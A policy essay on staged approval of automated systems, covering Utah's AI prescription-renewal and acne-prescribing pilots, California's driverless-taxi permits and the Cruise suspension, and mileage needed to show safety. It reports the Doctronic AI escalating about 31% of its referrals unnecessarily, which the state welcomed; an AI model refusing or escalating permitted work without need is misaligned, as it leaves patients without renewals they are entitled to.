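Suppose the old X-ray software made 3,000 readings with no dangerous misses. The developer runs the new version on the same images, and the two versions disagree on 40. Radiologists need to examine only those 40. If none is a new dangerous miss, the new version also has 3,000 readings without one, and the upper bound on its rate of dangerous misses is 1 in 1,000. This works only if the developer did not use those images to build the new version and radiologists caught any dangerous misses when they checked the old version's readings.

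Replay is much less useful when a system's actions affect what happens next. If a new insulin algorithm would have given a larger dose at noon, the glucose readings recorded that afternoon don't show what would have happened after that dose. Similarly, if a new version of a driverless car would have braked earlier, the driver behind might have reacted differently. Developers then have to rely on simulations, such as Medtronic's virtual patients, which may be wrong.

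Old cases also cannot show how the software will handle new equipment or a new kind of patient. To test this, a hospital can run the new version in the background while the old one stays in use. At 10,000 readings a month, this would produce 3,000 current cases in about nine days. For pumps and cars, a company can release the update to a small share of users first and return them to the old version if failures rise.

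Another approach is to repeat only the tests whose results a change could affect. CERRE notes that EU product guidance already allows this when a substantial modification requires a new assessment. This works well for a new screen layout or a replacement battery, but it is riskier for a neural network, because retraining it on images from portable machines can change how it reads images from fixed ones. Running the network on a sample of both kinds of image before and after retraining would show whether this had happened.

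Regulators also need to watch for gradual decline. If each version can be up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without breaking the rule. Fibresolve's fixed minimums limit how far performance can fall. Comparing every new version with the one the regulator originally approved would also help. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges that this would create more work for companies.

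A regulator can use different standards for keeping an updated system in use and for widening that use. If a developer finds a dangerous fault, it should be able to release a fix quickly after a short replay, because the alternative is to leave the fault in place. The regulator can then wait to widen the system's use until the new version has enough evidence of its own. The developer would lose some time, but it would have less reason to delay the fix if the regulator also counted the old evidence that still applied.

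## AI prescribing in Utah

Utah has come closer to staged authorisation than the FDA or the European Union. Since January 2026 it has let an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions, with physicians checking every renewal at first and fewer later. In October 2026 the state announced another pilot, in which an AI system from Nolla Health can write new prescriptions for acne.

The Doctronic agreement sets out its stages clearly, but unlike the rules for the Nolla pilot, it doesn't state how well the AI must perform to move from one stage to the next.

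### What the state agreed to waive

The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces it agrees.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but the parties signed it in October 2025. Schedule A, which contains the waiver, lets the AI authorise renewals for Utah residents for twelve months. The state's licensing division promises not to penalise Doctronic for practising without a licence, or physicians merely because their names appear on the AI's renewals. Doctronic need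 not keep a medical record for each patient, as telehealth providers normally must. Patients can still sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some experts think Doctronic's AI falls under the FDA's authority, and that the company's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, so in practice the state alone decides when the AI's use can widen.

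### How the AI renews a prescription

Patients first prove their identity and photograph an old label or pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it can issue a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician, which the agreement calls escalation. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. Patients pay $4, according to Mondaq.

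The signed agreement lists 192 permitted drugs. Some, such as vitamin E and melatonin, carry little risk. Others treat high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and a few are blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. The list excludes controlled substances and, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, injectables and drugs for attention disorders.

The list appears to include drugs that need routine laboratory tests, although the state says it excludes them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which makes that claim, also proposes requiring a recent blood test for patients renewing chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list. For people on blood thinners, it proposes extra questions and regular physician visits. Since the launch, the state has removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital,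 a barbiturate in some headache pills, leaving 190 drugs on the list.

### The three phases

Schedule B, Doctronic's own proposal, which the agreement makes binding, divides the pilot into phases with less and less review.

| Phase | Patients | Review in the signed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | A physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Physicians review every decision afterwards |
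| 3 | Everyone after that | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month |

Two news accounts describe review rules that the signed agreement does not support. Mondaq reported that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the 10% sampling would begin in phase two. The state has since changed the conditions for entering phase two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to that phase separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in the group and the office has approved the move. The FAQ reports no change to the amount of review in the later phases, so the table's last two rows still appear to be accurate.

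The new rule is better because, under the old one, the AI could have started renewing blood thinners without prior review after handling very few requests for them. The first 250 patients might mostly have wanted allergy tablets and blood pressure pills. If 50 of 250 error-free renewals were for blood thinners, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous errors with those drugs would be 6%.

However, the rule now counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. A group's 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people. If the AI misunderstands one person's medical history, it may repeat the mistake in each of that person's renewals.

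### A gate without a pass mark

In phase one, Schedule B requires Doctronic to report the share of requests that the AI approves, how often physicians agree with the AI, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy without technical problems. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. Phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed.

None of these measures has a pass mark, and Schedule A doesn't set one either. The FAQ's account of the later amendment mentions only the new count and the office's approval. According to the FAQ, a company must meet "the benchmarks in its agreement" before it moves on, but Doctronic's agreement names benchmarks without giving figures to meet.

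This combines a volume gate (see the first section) with officials' judgement. If physicians overruled the AI half the time, it would still reach 250 filled prescriptions, but more slowly.

The office can still use its judgement to protect patients. It could refuse to move the AI to the next stage because of one alarming case, as EASA can act on a single worrying engine shutdown. But unless the office sets a numerical threshold in advance, nobody outside it can predict which performance record would keep the AI from advancing, or check afterwards whether officials relaxed their standards.

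### What a clean record would show

If physicians found no dangerous errors in the first 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, by the rule of three. At that rate, the next 1,000 renewals would include 12 dangerous ones, and in phase two patients might take the pills before a physician reviewed the case. Finding no dangerous errors in all 1,250 renewals would lower the bound to 0.24%, or about 1 in 420.

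The original rule would have given a slightly weaker result, because it counted every patient the AI processed, including those it passed to a physician. In the early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. At that rate, only about 180 of the first 250 patients would have tested whether the AI approves renewals it should refuse, which gives a bound of 1.7%.

In phase three, errors could go unnoticed for months. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and 1 in 500 is dangerous. Physicians who review 5% of them would come across a dangerous one about every ten months, and the AI would issue about 20 in that time. Reviewing 10% would shorten the interval to about five months.

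Whether a bound of 0.24% is good enough depends on how often physicians renew prescriptions they should have stopped. The Policy Memorandum acknowledges that there is only limited precise national data on how carefully practices review renewals. The state therefore has no solid rate to compare the bound with.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Physicians working for Doctronic did the reviewing, as Fierce Healthcare notes.

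| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of cases |
| First physician agreed with the renewal | 91% of those |
| At least one of two physicians agreed | 97% of those |
| AI escalated the case to a physician | 28% of cases |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 69% of those |
| Physician found the escalation overly cautious | 31% of those |

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first physician did not agree with 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, and wanted more information in those cases, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed these cases and sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them, which raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%.

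The 97% that Doctronic has publicised is a lenient measure, because a second physician who reviews only the cases the first one questioned can raise the figure but never lower it. If the state had required both physicians to agree, the figure could not have exceeded 91%. It might have been lower, since a second physician might have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved.

But physicians often disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians agree on only nine renewals in ten, it would be unreasonable to expect the AI to match either of them every time. This comparison is more informative than the 97%, though it may hide differences in the kinds of mistakes the AI and physicians make.

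The results give percentages but not the number of cases. The upper bound on the objection rate would be nearly 8% with 3 objections in 100 renewals, but about 4% with 30 in 1,000.

The AI was more often too cautious than too lax. In the combined figures, physicians thought it had escalated unnecessarily in about 9% of all cases, and two physicians questioned its decision to renew in about 2%. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce the overcaution. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

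Tuning would weaken the evidence from phase one. The AI would begin to approve borderline cases that it used to escalate, and none of its earlier approvals would cover similar cases. The state could ask Doctronic to run the tuned version on old cases before counting the phase one record towards phase two. This could help because a physician has already examined each case the AI escalated.

### What physician agreement leaves out

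Reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a woman has taken the same blood pressure pill for years and her kidneys have begun to fail. She feels well, and her pharmacy records show that she collects the pills on time, so the AI recommends a renewal and the physician agrees. This case would count as a success in the statistics, even though a blood test, which neither of them saw, would have shown that she needed a different dose or drug.

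The Policy Memorandum also points out that a dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected but does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. It adds that this information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

In August 2026 Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues made this a central criticism in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They found no evidence in the public materials that the AI could see laboratory results or physicians' notes, and wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The American College of Physicians also told the medical board that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to work independently.

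Officials considered requiring Doctronic either to obtain each patient's health record or to have the patient speak to a clinician by video or phone. They decided against it, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and many may have no record to retrieve. The memorandum instead recommended requiring Doctronic to offer both options and document why a patient declines.

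The memorandum also argues that ordinary renewals often rest on little information. Busy practices approve them in batches, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on dispensing records. This is a fair reason not to hold the AI to a standard that physicians do not meet. But an emergency refill only covers a patient until the prescriber is available, whereas the AI may take the prescriber's place for several renewals. The comparison is also incomplete because, as the memorandum itself cautions, pharmacists and emergency doctors can see and talk to the patient.

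Agreement between physicians and the AI also does not measure what happens to patients afterwards. Doctronic must report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who bleeds after renewing a blood thinner will go to a hospital, which may never contact Doctronic. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also used a published risk scale to analyse the cases where physicians and the AI disagreed, and reported none above "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are mildly reassuring, but the pilot was small and physicians were still checking every renewal.

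### Nine months of requests

On 22 October 2026 KUER, a public radio station in Utah, published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of that report, Doctronic received 2,317 renewal requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, two physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

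The AI completed only about a quarter of the requests, although it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The two percentages probably have different denominators. The 72% figure may leave out people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list. If there were many such people, the AI completed few requests mainly because few reached a decision.

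The 13 objections are also reported without the number of requests that physicians reviewed. The objection rate would be 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests, and more than 2.2% if they reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed. The higher figure is more plausible, because both physicians questioned about 3% of recommended renewals in the early results, and at that rate 13 objections would come from about 430 renewals. If physicians reviewed 600 renewals, the upper bound on the objection rate would be about 3.4%.

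A physician's objection does not prove that a renewal was dangerous, but even if only 3 of these 13 would have injured someone, that is 3 in 600 renewals, or 1 in 200. In phase one, a physician can stop such a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, whereas in phase two the physician would object only after the AI had sent the prescription.

Nonalgorithmic's account leaves unclear who made the 13 objections. Doctronic's physicians reviewed the early cases, and the state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the company's data. If the volunteers made the objections, Doctronic's physicians may have let some of those renewals through. The match with the earlier 3% suggests the objections came from Doctronic's two-step review. Either way, an outside check matters because Doctronic's reviewers work for a company that gains when the AI moves to the next phase.

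Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the launch, and the state's FAQ, as of late October 2026, mentions no group of medications that had moved beyond it. Doctronic's website nevertheless advertises an AI with authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which describes a later phase. The pilot's original twelve-month term ended that October. The FAQ says the office can extend a pilot by twelve months, up to twice, but does not say whether it has extended Doctronic's.

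At the current pace, some medications may never leave phase one. The signed drug list has nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and blood thinners. If these are the groups in the new rule, they need 250 filled prescriptions each, or 2,250 in total. The AI completed fewer than 67 a month, so even if patients' requests were spread evenly across the groups, reaching that total would take almost three years. By then, even a pilot extended twice would be about to end. Common blood pressure drugs could reach 250 much sooner, which suits a staged approach because the AI would first gain independence with the drugs it has handled most often.

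### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the AI was already available to patients, even though Schedule B provides for sharing performance results with the board. Its main medical argument was that every renewal requires a physician to decide whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Without that check, it said, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

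The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They said the AI must show "consistent safety" before phase two, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to review the data with them. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and suggested that writing it outside a public meeting bypassed the state's open-meetings law.

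The state's reply defends phase one well. If a physician approves each renewal, the immediate risk to patients is similar to that of an ordinary practice renewing prescriptions remotely. But the board was also worried about later phases, and a promise of "consistent safety" without a number gave it little to examine. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

Suspending the pilot would also have had a drawback. Officials cite an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Even if he is right, there is not yet evidence that the pilot's patients take their medicines more reliably. After three months, the state had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later phases.

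Critics also question who would answer for a mistake. Jaiswal and colleagues note that after a physician's mistake, the patient can turn to a named person with a licence and insurance. Responsibility for the AI's mistake could fall on the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy or even the patient who accepted the terms of service. In May, officials proposed deleting a clause in which Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also wanted to exempt the pilot from a damages cap of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The FAQ now states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. A company that pays for its mistakes also has more reason to delay expansion until its AI is ready.

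Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of the drugs on the list low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which one permission quickly leads to much wider use of AI than anyone had planned. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that the state soon approved another company, Legion Health. It has since approved a third, August AI. Officials have asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs to Doctronic's list once the system has proved safe. Each company's phases limit only that company's AI, so they do not control how quickly AI prescribing spreads across the state.

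### Nolla's acne pilot

The Nolla agreement is the first state-regulated path for an AI to issue initial prescriptions, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). The AI has to assess the patient's skin and choose a treatment, which is a wider task than renewing a drug that a physician has already chosen. In return, it may prescribe only low-risk acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. Under rules the state calls "hard stops", it must refuse or escalate any patient who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

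KLIF reports that physicians must still review every case. According to the state's FAQ, two independent physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy, and the AI must meet a numerical standard before the company can apply for lighter review.

| | Doctronic | Nolla, according to the state's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | A physician approves each renewal | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
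| First gate | 250 filled prescriptions in a medication group, and the office's approval | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across "hundreds of cases"; the company then applies to move on |
| Second stage | Review of every decision afterwards | Weekly review afterwards |
| Third stage | Monthly review of 5–10% | Monthly review of at least 10%, and of every reported harm or disagreement |
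| Automatic step back | None | Full physician review after severe harm or a critical failure |

Even with 100 cases, a 95% pass mark separates stronger AIs from weaker ones reasonably well. An AI that physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100, while one with a long-run rate of 97% has about a 92% chance. But the result depends heavily on what counts as agreement. On Doctronic's early figures, an AI would fail if the state counted only the first physician's opinion (91%) and pass if approval from either of two physicians were enough (97%). The FAQ does not specify which definition applies to Nolla.

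The rule on hard stops is a more direct test of safety, but only patients whom the AI should refuse can test it. Suppose one applicant in ten is pregnant or has another reason for refusal. A group of 100 patients would include about ten such people, and an AI that missed one hard stop in ten would have a 35% chance of catching them all. With 500 patients, that chance would fall to 0.5%. The strength of the test therefore depends on how many cases the state means by "hundreds", which the FAQ does not specify.

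Nolla must report severe harm or a critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. This automatic step back also goes further than the aviation rules, which let the regulator decide how to respond to a high shutdown rate. Its weakness, as with Doctronic, is that it depends on somebody telling the company about the harm.

Oddly, the stricter gate applies to acne creams and the looser one to blood thinners. The difference may reflect what officials learned from the first pilot, or that starting a treatment is harder than continuing one. The state has also begun to involve outsiders earlier, launching the October pilots together with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

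The state now expects companies to publish a report every quarter, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Each report should give the pilot's current phase, the date of each move to a new phase and the results that justified it. It should also compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with each other. If Doctronic published such a report when its first group of drugs moved to phase two, outsiders could see what standard the state had applied, even though the agreement never set one.

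## Driverless taxi permits in California and the suspension of Cruise

California has licensed self-driving cars in stages since 2014. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Three weeks later, the state suspended the company's driverless permits. Regulators have since rewritten the rules, which now require a minimum number of test miles before each stage but set no maximum crash rate.

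### Two agencies, two sets of permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission licenses the taxi service. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides needs permission from both.

The DMV's first rules, in 2014, required a driver inside every test car. In 2017 the department proposed rules for testing without a driver and for deployment, which means use by the public outside a test programme (California DMV, *Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2017). The table shows the main things a company had to provide at each step when Cruise was applying.

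| DMV permit | What it allows | What the company had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Free rides, with a trained driver ready to take over | $5 million of insurance or similar cover; earlier trials under controlled conditions |
| Driverless testing | Free rides with nobody at the wheel | A link to remote staff; a plan for dealing with police; notice to local authorities |
| Deployment | Commercial use | A summary of test miles, methods and collisions; enough testing to satisfy the DMV that the cars were safe |

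The utilities commission issues pilot permits, which allow only free rides, and deployment permits, which allow fares. To charge for driverless rides, a company must already hold the DMV's deployment permit and give the commission a passenger safety plan.

In its DMV application, the company proposes the places, roads and weather in which its cars will drive themselves, and certifies that they cannot do so outside those limits. To lift a limit, it applies to amend the permit. Cruise's first permission for paid driverless rides, in 2022, covered part of San Francisco late at night, at low speeds and not in heavy rain or fog.

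Starting on quiet streets was sensible, but neither agency had published a failure rate that would qualify a company for the next stage. In an earlier round of rulemaking, the AAA motoring clubs complained that the California DMV's data and criteria for approving testing or deployment were unclear, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* on testing without a driver.

### From full access to suspension

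In August 2023 the utilities commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at all hours, which Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023) describes as full access to the city. San Francisco had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first and expand the service incrementally, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). The commission instead lifted Cruise's limits on area and hours together, which made it harder to trace any later rise in crashes to either change.

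About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed.

According to the DMV's suspension order (California DMV, 2023), at about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October another vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph before stopping again.

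Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the order, the video officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, with no end date. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). This returned the company to the first of the DMV's three steps, where it could still have collected evidence.

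In 2024 the utilities commission, the federal road-safety regulator and federal prosecutors each penalised Cruise over its accounts of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

### A fault in the car and a fault in the company

The DMV gave four legal grounds for the suspensions. Two were about the danger from the cars and two were about the company's conduct, and these two kinds of problem call for different remedies.

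The order criticises the Cruise car's second movement, which increased the risk of further injury, but does not blame the car for the first impact. Pulling over is often right, but the software also had to identify when moving would be more dangerous than staying still. Cruise had reasons to avoid blocking the road. California asks companies to explain how a car whose driving system fails will move out of traffic where practicable, and federal regulators had opened an investigation in December 2022 into Cruise cars that stopped in traffic and could not continue.

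A single crash can reveal a fault that every car running the same software shares, even though it is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. The DMV used this reasoning when it suspended Cruise's driverless testing as well as the deployment permit under which the car in the crash was operating. The department doubted that Cruise's test cars would behave any better.

Driving more miles would have been a slow way to find this fault. If a pedestrian ended up underneath a driverless car once in five million miles, a 100,000-mile test would have a 2% chance of including such a case. Engineers could instead put a dummy under a car on a closed track, much as makers of insulin pumps feed their systems false glucose readings.

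The DMV also relied on Cruise to describe its own crashes, which a software fix would not have changed. For ten days, the DMV had an incomplete account of this crash while Cruise's driverless cars remained in service. If a company leaves out the worst part of one crash, the regulator has reason to doubt its other reports, including those that seem to show a low failure rate.

Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shown officials the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to play it but had trouble with the connection, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Even by the firm's account, Cruise knew about the dragging and did not make sure that the DMV knew.

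Automatic recording would make regulators less dependent on what a company chooses to mention. California requires a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The rule sets no minimum for the time after a collision, which is when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. The new rules do require companies to explain how they collect and analyse data after a crash.

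### Why takeovers were a poor measure

For years, the best-known figures on self-driving cars in California were counts of disengagements, times when a car left autonomous mode during testing, often because the test driver took over. Companies reported these counts to the DMV, and newspapers ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The California DMV has now dropped these reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules explains that the reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. A driver who takes over early near a school may be doing the job well. Companies also differed in which takeovers they considered reportable, so a company could have a low count because it used a narrow definition.

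The choice of route could affect a company's reported takeover rate as much as the software does. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 10,000 miles in the suburbs and one per 1,000 miles downtown. A company that does 90% of its testing in the suburbs would report one takeover per 5,300 miles. If it divided its miles equally between the two, it would report one per 1,800 with the same software, a rate nearly three times as high.

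Using the count to decide which companies were ready for driverless testing would also have given them a reason to discourage takeovers. Test drivers who waited a little longer before taking over would have improved the figures but put other people at risk. Once a company removed its drivers, there would have been no human takeovers in the car to count, just when the regulator most needed to know how the car was performing.

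The DMV now asks companies for more specific measures. During testing with a driver, they report takeovers that respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or loss of capability that stops the system from driving reliably. They also report hard braking. For driverless cars, they report immobilisations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. According to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the department had been hearing about these stalls since 2021 and 2022 but had not required companies to report them. The state had therefore widened Cruise's service without requiring DMV reports of a known failure.

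The new measures also depend on definitions. If every sensor and computer is working but the software misjudges a cyclist, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned and leave the takeover out of its report. Airline crews can similarly keep an engine problem out of the shutdown rate by idling the engine instead of shutting it down. Manufacturers asked for the switch away from disengagements, and they benefit from a shorter list of reportable events. The DMV can request details of particular incidents only if it knows they happened.

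### What California proposed and adopted

The DMV published its proposal on 25 April 2025, revised it twice after public comments, and announced the final rules on 28 April 2026. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the proposed minimums for driverless testing were 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The final rules kept those figures, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) confirms that they apply at each phase. The table gives the test miles required on public roads.

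| Vehicle | Before driverless testing | Before driverless deployment | Before widening a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 50,000 with a driver | 50,000 more without one | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicles, such as campus shuttles | 10,000 with a driver | 10,000 more without one | 10,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 with a driver | 500,000 more without one | 250,000 |

At each step, truck companies may drive up to four-fifths of the required miles outside California, in similar conditions. Car companies must drive all of their required miles in the state, because the DMV considers places such as San Francisco unusually complex.

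Other parts of the proposal changed more, often after objections from the industry.

| Subject | Proposed in April 2025 | Adopted in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | Monthly reports | No reports; system failures instead |
| Length of a testing permit | One year | Two years, as before |
| Major changes to the safety case during testing | Notify the DMV within ten working days | Describe them in the next application, or when asked |
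| Truck routes | List every route | No list |
| Small driverless buses | Banned | Allowed for public bodies and universities |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. California now requires each application to include a description of one, covering areas such as cybersecurity and the safety of the AI. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it.

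California DMV's *Order to Adopt* (2025), which contains the deployment rules, lists seven changes that need an amended permit. A company must apply before it:

- changes the level of automation
- uses a new type of road
- raises the top speed by more than 15 mph
- enters a new area
- removes a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- adds a new make or model of vehicle
- changes its days or hours of operation

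The list does not include fleet size, which the proposed federal drone permits would limit, or software updates. A company could therefore go from 100 cars to 1,000 without amending its DMV permit. Applicants for a testing permit must give their current software version, but the department treats it only as a marker because versions change so often. A car approved for 30 mph could also go up to 45 without an amendment, although it would then carry more than twice as much energy into a crash.

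The rules also let the DMV restrict part of a permit when full suspension would go too far. It can order a company to run fewer cars, avoid certain areas, roads or weather, operate for fewer hours, or put a person back in the vehicle. It can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The DMV asked Cruise to cut its fleet in August 2023, and it can now order such a cut under an explicit procedure.

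A restriction works best when it matches the cause of the failure. If a car misreads traffic lights in low sun, keeping it off the road at dawn and dusk would reduce the failure rate, while shrinking the fleet would reduce only the number of failures. For a fault like the one in the Cruise car, which could appear on any street at any hour, a trained driver in the vehicle would offer more protection than limiting the hours or the fleet size.

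To get a restriction lifted, the company sends the DMV data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules set no minimum mileage or performance standard for the repaired car. The DMV could set both in each order.

The utilities commission's requirements for robotaxi companies have not changed, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The law firm also reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have promised to challenge the new rules in court.

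### Experience or performance?

The DMV based the 50,000-mile minimum on the testing records of companies it had already approved for driverless testing. It based the figure for trucks on testing in other places. According to the department, reaching the minimum shows that a company has "sufficient experience" to apply, and officials then judge each application as a whole.

The minimum therefore covers only the amount of driving, so a car that had hit several parked vehicles could still meet it. Officials assess performance only at the next stage, when they examine the collisions, hard braking and other failures. They must be satisfied that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk", but Covington points out that the rules do not define this term. As with the first AI prescribing pilot in Utah, outsiders cannot tell in advance which record would fail.

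Even a perfect record over this distance would prove little about serious crashes. If a car drove 50,000 miles without a driver and injured nobody, the upper bound on its rate of injury crashes would be about 1 in 17,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 11,000 miles a year would have an injury crash about every 18 months. The earlier 50,000 miles are weaker evidence because a safety driver was there to prevent crashes.

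A large company can also meet the mileage requirements quickly. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in ten days, and the 25,000 miles needed to enter a new area in five. All of those days might be dry. The rules require testing "throughout the intended operational design domain", meaning the full range of conditions in which the car is supposed to work, but they set no minimum for each condition. If 1% of the 50,000 miles were in fog, the company would have 500 miles of evidence about fog.

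The minimum is more useful for detecting common failures. A car that stalls once every 5,000 miles would stall ten times in 50,000 miles on average, so the problem would almost certainly show up. The DMV could turn this part of the test into a performance gate by allowing no more than one stall in 50,000 driverless miles. A car that passed would have an upper bound on its stall rate of about one per 10,500 miles.

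But a limit on stalls alone would favour cars that move when they should stay stopped, as the Cruise car did. The department would also need to count unsafe movements, and test the cars in the rarest and most dangerous situations on a closed track.

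## How many miles show that a driverless car is safe

California's minimum of 50,000 test miles provides little evidence about injuries and almost none about deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless car would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. At the time, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026.

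### Where the 275 million comes from

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car must cover about three times the average distance between deaths, without causing one, to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher:

3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Measuring more common failures takes much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless car matches that rate.

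*Driverless Future* objects that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes raises the figure only to 291 million miles. A reply on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes the deeper objection that the calculation ignores everything engineers knew about the car before it set off.

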